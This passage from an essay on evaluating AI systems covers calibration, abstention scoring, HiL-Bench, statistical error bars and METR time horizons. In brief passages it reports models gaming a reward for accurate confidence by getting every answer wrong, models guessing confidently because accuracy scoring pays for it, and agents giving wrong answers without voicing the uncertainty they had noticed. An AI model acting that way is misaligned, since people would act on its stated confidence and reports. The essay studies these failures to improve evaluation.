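The measured error depends on how the evaluator divides the answers into bins. If the evaluator merges the two lower bins, the overconfidence in one cancels the underconfidence in the other, and the error falls to 8 points without any change in the answers.

A low calibration error doesn't make the confidence figures useful, either. A system that is right 74% of the time and reports 74% confidence on every claim has no calibration error, but its figures can't help the insurer choose which claims to review. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which researchers rewarded a model only for accurate confidence. The trained model got every answer wrong but reported almost no confidence in its answers, so its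 calibration error was only half a point.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability of being right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

and a system does best by stating *q* honestly. The second term shrinks as *q* approaches 0 or 1, so a model can also improve its Brier score by knowing more, with no improvement in calibration.

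### Answer sets with a chosen success rate

Conformal prediction, which Hawkins mentions as a way to attach uncertainty to numerical forecasts, uses past results to give a guarantee about new cases. The system returns a set of possible answers, and the set contains the true one at a rate that the evaluator chooses. For a rate of 90%, the insurer could proceed as follows:

1. Take 99 past claims that were not in the training data and whose correct decisions are known.
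2. Give each claim a score of 1 minus the probability that the system assigned to the correct decision.
3. Sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new claim, score every possible decision in the same way and keep those at or below the cut-off.

With *n* past cases and a permitted miss rate *α*, the cut-off is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. If the cut-off is 0.8, the set includes every decision that the system gives a probability of at least 20%. For a claim with probabilities of 95% for paying, 4% for refusing and 1% for investigating, the set contains only paying. If the probabilities are 55%, 40% and 5%, it contains both paying and refusing, so the system should refer the claim.

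The guarantee holds if the new claim comes from the same source as the other 99. The score of its correct decision is then equally likely to take any of 100 places in the order, and 90 of those places are within the cut-off. The guarantee holds even when the system's probabilities are badly calibrated, although the sets may then be too large to be useful.

The 90% is an average over all claims. If one claim in ten is for flood damage, the sets could contain the correct decision for 95% of the other claims and only 45% of the flood claims. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, so it no longer holds if the firm rewrites its policies or a new kind of fraud appears. This is a serious limit for AGI, which should be able to handle unfamiliar work. An evaluator can measure the effect by setting the cut-off on old material and then counting how often the sets contain the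 correct answer for later material, or for a group that developers left out of training.

### What a wrong answer costs

Most benchmarks ask for neither confidence figures nor answer sets, but a scoring rule can still reward a system for knowing its limits. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A system with a probability *p* of being right can expect to score

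*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

if it answers, which is more than zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and answering pays only above 75% confidence.

| | Answers everything | Abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 45 |
| Plain accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Score at *t* = 0.75 | 60 − 3 × 40 = −60 | 50 − 3 × 5 = +35 |

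These two systems tie when *t* is about 0.22, so the cautious one is better for anyone who would rather have no answer than one with, say, a 30% chance of being right.

Plain accuracy sets *t* to zero, so any guess that might be right is worth making. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues (2025), three of the four employed by OpenAI, argue that this is why models keep stating falsehoods confidently. In their account, the errors start when a model first learns to predict text, because it can't infer an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model at that stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but developers choose between models by their benchmark scores. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and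 colleagues checked gave no credit for "I don't know".

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, adds experiments with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, though it made nearly four times as many errors. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost three, o4-mini would score about −210 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −46. When the instructions told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first test came from declining to answer more often, not from knowing less.

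They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, as some human exams do. They tested this on four leading models of the time, using a safeguard that has the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, in Grok 4's case from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the penalty, the safeguard raised every model's score. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a program that always answers "I don't know" would have scored.

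Replies to this argument mostly qualify it or add other causes. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) agrees that grading encourages guessing, but says the incentive is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where even a random guess may be right. On an open question, a guess helps only if the model has some idea of the answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. One is a mathematical proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The other is that developers train models on human ratings, and raters prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* responds to claims of inevitability by pointing out that a model can abstain. The point about raters is harder to dismiss, because changing how benchmarks are scored wouldn't change what raters like.

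The experiments show which behaviour a grading rule rewards, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that handles explicitly stated penalties well might still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary request.

Training with penalties changes how models behave. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy much more closely after training with varying risk thresholds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training the Beam model on questions that it had sometimes answered wrongly and sometimes declined to answer. It reports that confident errors became rarer, while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed about the same. The report lists accuracy, wrong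 answers and abstentions separately, because a single index can hide whether a model guesses when it should abstain or abstains too often to be useful.

### Do the most accurate models know their limits best?

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and ignores abstentions, which is equivalent to setting *t* at 0.5. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model in the October 2026 edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score. The published figures are enough to estimate how often each model is wrong and how the models would compare under other penalties for wrong answers.

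| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (the published net score) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | about 45 | about 2 |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but Carbon is the better choice for an employer when errors would do serious damage. A third model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly. That rate alone is a poor measure of competence. In an earlier edition, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that almost always declined to answer when it couldn't answer correctly.

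Abstaining is only a yes-or-no sign of confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a finer measure, asking 15 models to state their confidence as a percentage with each answer to 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some questions were mathematical or spatial. Others were about a particular word in a famous book, or something hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among the four options and reporting 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Five models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

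ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the evidence at the top is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 82.7%, and tied with Claude Opus 4.6 for the best Brier score, 0.103. The human volunteer makes the point better. With internet access and a minute per question, this person got only 70.5% right but scored 0.105, because good judgement about which answers to trust made up for most of the missing knowledge.

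Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, allows a comparison over a wider range of models. The data company Scale AI ranks models on it by accuracy and also publishes their calibration error. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces its figures for eight models in February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 45.9%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest calibration error, 46 points compared with Gemini's 50. Across the eight models, however, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order. Some of that agreement is automatic, because an overconfident model's calibration error falls as its accuracy rises, even if its confidence stays the same. A model that is always 90% confident has an error of 85 points if it gets 5% right and 45 points if it gets 45% right, although it is no better at telling its right answers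 from its wrong ones.

Rankings by accuracy and by calibration overlap but differ. On Humanity's Last Exam, the four most accurate models are also the four best calibrated, but in a different order. Stronger models tend to be better calibrated, but the most accurate model is often not the one whose answers an employer can most safely leave unchecked.

### A simulated office

A system taking a quiz gets one question at a time and only has to decide whether it knows the answer, but in an office it first has to notice that there is a problem. Hawkins would test this by running his office job, with its inbox and manual, in a simulator. The evaluator writes the manual so that a few rules conflict in a small share of cases. In those cases, the system should ask for more information or, if that can't resolve the conflict, refer the case for review.

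Hawkins numbers the conflicting rules 7 and 42 but doesn't say what they contain. Rule 7 might require staff to pay claims under £500 on the day they arrive, and rule 42 might require them to hold any claim from a customer whose premium is overdue. A £300 claim comes in from a customer whose last payment is missing from the file. The system should ask the accounts department whether the customer has paid. If not, the two rules contradict each other and a manager has to choose which to follow.

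Only one of Hawkins's three prompts for the job, the one without hints, tests whether the system can find such a conflict unaided. He doesn't provide a scoring rule, and accuracy would be a bad one. If 50 of 1,000 cases contain a conflict, a system that never notices any can still get 95% right. A system that refers every case catches all 50 but saves no work. An evaluator therefore needs to measure both recall (the share of conflicts the system raised) and precision (the share of its questions and referrals that were necessary). If the system raises 60 cases and 40 are real conflicts, its recall is 80% and its precision is 67%. The evaluator can also make conflicts rarer to see whether the system still notices one after hundreds of routine cases.

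### Agents that should stop and ask

A benchmark for coding agents already works much like this simulator. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 software and database tasks and put three to five gaps in each. Some information was missing, some was ambiguous and some was contradictory. One task, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague, which replies usefully only if the question concerns one of the gaps. The benchmark combines precision and recall into one figure:

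*Ask-F1* = 2 × *precision* × *recall* / (*precision* + *recall*)

An agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores only 14.5%. The table shows results on the database tasks, where a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
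| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

With full information, the four models scored within five points of each other. When they had to ask for missing information, the best model solved seven times as many tasks as the worst. No model solved more than 9.4% of the software tasks.

The test's design exaggerates the lapses in judgement behind these falls. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve without asking, and an agent has to find every gap to succeed. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in only 14% of attempts. The results are good evidence that agents asked too little, but they don't show how often an ordinary assignment would go wrong.

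When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking good questions, it learned to ask better ones and solved more tasks, and the gains carried over between software and databases. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads a later HiL-Bench leaderboard from Scale Labs with a score of 79.67, ahead of MuseSpark 1.3 and GPT-6 Astra. Claude models lead the site's leaderboards for writing software tests and answering questions about code, and neither Muse model is in the top three on either. Current systems seem to rank differently on asking questions than on coding.

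An agent may also notice a problem but not report it. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, gave agents tasks in which sources contradicted each other or contradicted what the underlying model believed. The agents referred to the conflicting answers most often in the first tenth of their work, yet some of the more accurate agents gave wrong final answers without expressing any uncertainty. Instructing agents to report uncertainty often made them do so more, but also lowered their accuracy.

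Sun and colleagues measure reporting only on tasks that the agent got wrong. An agent that ended every answer with "this may be incorrect" would get a perfect score on that measure, so an evaluator should also count warnings attached to right answers.

Stopping too soon is also a mistake. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests coding agents on repairs that are interrupted by a fault in their environment. It counts both the agents that keep trying after the evidence shows they can't succeed and those that hand over a problem they could have fixed. How readily an agent should ask depends partly on who is available to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person supervising several agents at once, so a question may have to wait behind others. In the insurer's case, if a backlog raised the cost of a review from £20 to £100, the system should refer a claim only when its chance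 of error was above 20%, instead of 4%. A fair test would give the system the cost of an interruption, then change that figure and check whether the system's behaviour changes to match.

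## Putting error bars on scores and comparing them over time

Suppose the insurer gives two models the same 500 past claims, chosen at random. The first model decides 82% of them correctly and the second 80%. Before paying more for the first model, the insurer needs to know whether that model's two-point lead would persist on other claims.

### One comparison, calculated two ways

If the insurer treats the results as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

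√(0.82 × 0.18 / 500 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 500) = 0.0248

or about 2.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed difference, so it runs from −2.9 to +6.9 points. If the insurer repeated the test many times with fresh claims, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference.

But the models decided the same claims. If the sample happened to contain many easy ones, both scores rose, and that luck cancels out when the insurer subtracts one score from the other. A paired comparison accounts for this by comparing the models on each claim.

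| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First model right** | 375 | 35 |
| **First model wrong** | 25 | 65 |

Only the 60 claims that one model got right and the other got wrong help to separate them. If *b* is the number that only the first model got right, *c* the number that only the second got right, and *n* the total, then

*standard error* = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(60 − 0.2) / 500 = 0.0155

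and the interval shrinks to about −1 to +5 points. It still includes zero, so the insurer can't be confident that the first model is better. If the same pattern continued, the paired comparison would need about 1,150 claims to exclude zero, and the unpaired one about 2,950.

Pairing requires no extra testing, but it does require the result for each item, and many developers publish only a total. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmark articles they reviewed.

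### Clusters, repeated runs and unasked questions

Both calculations assume that each claim is a separate piece of evidence. If the 500 claims came from 100 storms, with five claims from each, a model that misread the storm clause in the policy could fail all five together. The variance then grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of claims per storm and *ρ* is the correlation, within a storm, of the differences between the two models' results. With *ρ* = 0.3 the factor is 2.2, and the paired interval widens to about −2.5 to +6.5 points. Reading-comprehension benchmarks with several questions per passage have the same problem.

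A language model can also give different answers to the same question on different runs. Suppose the variance in the second model's results is 0.16 per claim, with 0.10 coming from differences between claims and 0.06 from random variation between runs. Its 80% score then has a standard error of 1.8 points with one run per claim and 1.5 with ten, and more runs cannot bring it below 1.4. An evaluator who treated ten runs on 500 claims as 5,000 independent results would calculate a standard error of 0.6 points, which is far too small.

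How much of this error matters depends on the question. If the insurer only wants to know how the model does on these 500 claims, the choice of claims adds no error, and ten runs of each bring the standard error down to about 0.35 points. If it wants to predict next year's results, the claims are a sample and the standard error is 1.5 points. In its current guidance, NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from "generalized accuracy" over the items and trials an evaluator might have used (cited in Costa, 2026, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*).

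Even the larger error is too small when the items aren't a random sample. The items of an AGI benchmark can't be a random sample because there is no list of tasks to draw them from, so an interval around the score leaves out the uncertainty about whether the designers chose the right kinds of task.

### Scores that move while the model stays the same

Costa models a benchmark score as the model's underlying ability, as measured by a particular version of a particular benchmark, plus random error. The score also depends on the prompts or agent software, the computing budget, the judge and the date. Changing any of these can move the score even if the model stays the same, and a sampling interval doesn't account for these changes.

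Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, are an extreme example of how much a harness can change a score. Smaller effects are easy to miss. In January, METR (2026) moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and ran five models on the same tasks in both. The intervals around each model's two overall estimates overlapped widely. But when METR compared the results task by task, it found that GPT-4o and o3 had done significantly better in Vivaria.

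Costa also cites research on the other influences. A fixed token limit can understate what a model can do, or change which of two models scores higher if one makes better use of extra reasoning. When a language model grades the answers, switching to a different grader can change the scores of the same answers. An evaluator who compares this year's model with last year's should therefore run both under the same conditions instead of taking last year's score from a published table.

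### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known attempt to measure progress over years is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

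1. Skilled professionals try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length.
2. An AI agent makes six independent attempts at each task.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the task's length.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the curve as

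ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, and METR estimates *α* and *β* for each model. Version 1.1 of the test, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For 29% of them METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's figure.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points on the curve imply a *β* of about 0.4, which gives a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task and 43% on an eight-hour one. The curve is so shallow that, near the middle, overestimating the model's success rate by ten percentage points doubles its estimated horizon.

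A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and the tasks are self-contained, with solutions that software can check. Results on ordinary work can be very different. For instance, the success rates OpenAI reported for its agents' research tasks in October imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours.

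Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He estimates a time horizon on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of that gap comes from the difference between newcomers and experts. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that METR's own engineers did tasks from its code about ten times as fast as the people METR had hired to time them. Naam's comparison also relies on extrapolated horizons instead of measured ones, but it is still a good reason not to read a time horizon as a forecast of what an agent can do at a particular company.

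### Why 12 hours could mean 5 or 66

METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. That was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

METR gets such intervals by bootstrapping. It draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then does the same for the tasks within each family and the runs of each task, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing whole families accounts for clustering, since the 228 tasks belong to only 79 families.

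The upper limit was so high because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. To locate the 50% point, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. When a random draw leaves out several of the few tasks it failed, the fitted curve stays high and crosses 50% at a much longer task length. The longest tasks took people about 30 hours, so 66 hours is an extrapolation. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

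Becker's figure of 14.5 hours was probably METR's first estimate, which a correction later lowered to 12 hours. In March, METR (2026) reported fixing a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' horizons. The fix lowered them by up to 20%, which is much less than the sampling error, but it lowered several models' horizons at once, so it also changed the apparent trend.

The shortage of suitable tasks was an older problem. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that in 2025 the leading models' horizons rose from one hour to four, a range in which the first version of the test had only 14 tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could take a month off to do it.

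The published intervals also treat the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis allowing for errors in those times, and the intervals widened by 14%. Counting the people who failed a task, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, although ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias, which is that METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks.

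Two models' intervals can overlap even when METR's test can distinguish the models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues from overlapping intervals that the test can't distinguish GPT-4 from Claude Sonnet 3.5, which came out 15 months later. But both models attempted largely the same tasks, so their errors are related, as with the insurer's two models. The right check is to fit both models to each random draw of tasks and count how often the newer one comes out ahead.

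### METR's newer tasks

The next large rise came in May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus answered people who thought the model had exceeded what the chart could measure. He argued that it had exhausted the tasks only at a 50% success rate, and that requiring 80% or 95% would leave plenty of room for higher scores. Naam put the model's time horizon at 80% success at about four hours.

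That is a fair objection to using 50% as a sign of reliable work, but raising the standard doesn't entirely solve the measurement problem. METR says that estimating a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks are broken, a model can't score above 98%, even if its true success rate is 99%.

METR published a revised test on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revised test adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker where the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new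 AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The longer tasks make it possible to measure stronger models, but their human completion times are less certain. Even in the previous version, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

### Joining one version to the next

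Replacing a test makes it harder to compare models over time. When METR moved from version 1.0 to 1.1 in January, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The table gives its old and new estimates, in minutes, for seven of the 14 models it re-estimated.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
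| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

With METR's new set of tasks, the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so progress over the same period now looks faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers the new set an improvement overall.

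Costa measured this kind of shift by plotting the logarithms of seven models' horizons in version 1.1 against those in version 1.0. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same amount and leaves growth rates unchanged. He found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, if one model's horizon is twice as long as another's in version 1.0, it is 2.3 times as long in version 1.1.

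Seven models are few for such a calculation. Applying the same method to the figures in the table gives a slope of about 1.26, which drops to 1.03 without the two versions of GPT-4. Most of the apparent stretching therefore depends on how well METR measured these two old models, which could do only very short tasks. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% change in scale would take roughly 23 to 31 models that had taken both versions of the test.

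Whether a new exam appears to shift scores or stretch the scale can also depend on the units. Costa compared the scores of six models tested on both MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. He found a slope of 0.976 when he converted the scores to log-odds, 1.312 with plain percentages and 1.984 with logarithms. The log-odds slope suggests that the new exam shifts every score by about the same amount, while the logarithmic slope suggests that it stretches the scale to about twice its length. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and more answer options, so it isn't simply a new edition of the same exam.

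Costa had set out to forecast progress from the computing power that developers use for training. He gathered public records up to 12 August 2026 on 62 systems. He found a compute estimate for 43 and a METR horizon for 26, but only seven had both. None of the 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had a horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate. A curve relating compute to horizon would therefore be based on seven points, all from closed systems.

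METR's time-horizon programme also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record (73.2%). If METR's tasks favoured a certain style of model, all 52 would share that bias. Costa chose the systems himself, partly because they suited the forecast he was attempting, and he says his record is an audit sample, not a census. The percentages therefore can't show how concentrated AI evaluation is in general. The small overlap between public compute figures and METR's horizons is harder to dismiss, because anyone who tries to relate the two will encounter it.

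### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Lee's example is MMLU, on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Once the leading models all scored between 88% and 93%, the differences between them could have been noise, and developers stopped reporting the scores.

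Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The most systematic evidence is a 2026 study of sixty benchmarks by Mubashara Akhtar, Anka Reuel and colleagues. Costa infers from such work that evaluators also have to measure how a benchmark's items age. A chart that ignores this ageing will show progress slowing as scores approach the ceiling, regardless of how fast the models are improving.

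METR's time-horizon chart has no maximum score, so estimated horizons keep rising even as models saturate the task set. The error bars also widen, because there are few tasks left that the models fail. The estimates can then overstate or understate progress, whereas on an ordinary benchmark progress is hard to see once scores are near the maximum.

### What a step on the vertical axis means

Even well below the ceiling, equal gains in percentage points don't mean equal gains in ability. A rise from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, while a rise from 98% to 99% removes half the errors. Which gain matters more depends on the use. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which is useless until it almost never fails, with a system for making scientific breakthroughs, which would be valuable even if it rarely succeeded.

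One argument is that benchmark scores can rank models but can't measure the distance between them. If one pupil gets six questions right out of ten and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but we wouldn't conclude that she is 50% better. Converting scores to log-odds doesn't solve the problem, because the size of each step then depends on the conversion formula. Describing progress as "acceleration" or "slowdown" requires a scale on which every step is the same size.

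Time horizons don't avoid the problem, even though an hour is a fixed unit. Lewis finds that a model's horizon roughly doubles with every six percentage points it gains on METR's tasks. A series of models that gained 12 points every year would therefore make a straight line on a chart of scores and a steepening curve on a chart of hours, even though both charts show the same results. He also points out that Opus 4.6's horizon of 719 minutes is more than twice Opus 4.5's 293. If ability were proportional to hours, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all the progress before it, going back to the first computers.

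METR measured the human times separately, and the tasks that models learned to do later take people much longer, so the exponential curve isn't just an effect of the formula. Lewis explains the curve by saying that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. A strong student might need seconds for one problem and weeks for another, even though the second isn't a hundred thousand times harder in any ordinary sense.

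Nguyen and Fithian tested how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI, using 26 models' results on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve and estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. So moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than the standard method did. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they find human time a good guide to difficulty overall.

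An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by choosing units that matter for a decision. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person produce the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where human contributors spend about $2,500 of working time for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, but the apparent gains of two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were noise. An employer can use a dollar figure directly, but this one applies only to that contest and changes with wages and the price of computing.

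### Does a bend show that progress is accelerating?

METR's chart appears to bend upward around 2024. The doubling time is about seven months over the whole period since 2019, but in version 1.1 it is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. People have taken this as evidence that progress has sped up.

Noise in the latest measurement can account for some of the apparent acceleration. The leading model's estimated horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling every three months. But the interval for Opus 4.6, the February model, runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be anywhere from nearly five months to under two. Lee concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the acceleration was real.

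The design of METR's test may also have contributed. The easiest quarter of its tasks are single actions that take people seconds or minutes, and most of the rest are longer projects with many steps. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its score on single actions rises by five points, but its chance of completing a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60% (0.9¹⁰ to 0.95¹⁰). Steady progress would therefore look faster once models moved on to the longer tasks, and Lewis finds the bend at about that point. He suspects that indices combining many benchmarks bend in 2024 for a similar reason, because designers began releasing many more reasoning tests just as reasoning models appeared. If so, the two charts don't confirm each other.

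The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found would have a similar effect, because models passed through it between GPT-4, at about four minutes, and o1, at 40 minutes in December 2024. Neither explanation accounts for the growth since then from one hour to many hours, which occurred entirely among the longer tasks.

A second bend in the trend has had more influence on policy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own combined index, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's broader estimate, which also allows for other evidence, is a speed-up of about 2 times, somewhere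 between 1.3 and 3.

Both ranges exclude 1, so chance variation in the scores is an unlikely explanation. But the result depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, and that the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't check those models, and METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative.

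The comparison also depends on the period before the bend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. METR adds that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement, but that further automation of research could make its estimate too low.

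A curve of scores can't show what caused the bend, because each of the proposed explanations would produce the same bend. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration, with a large margin of error, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, and he notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

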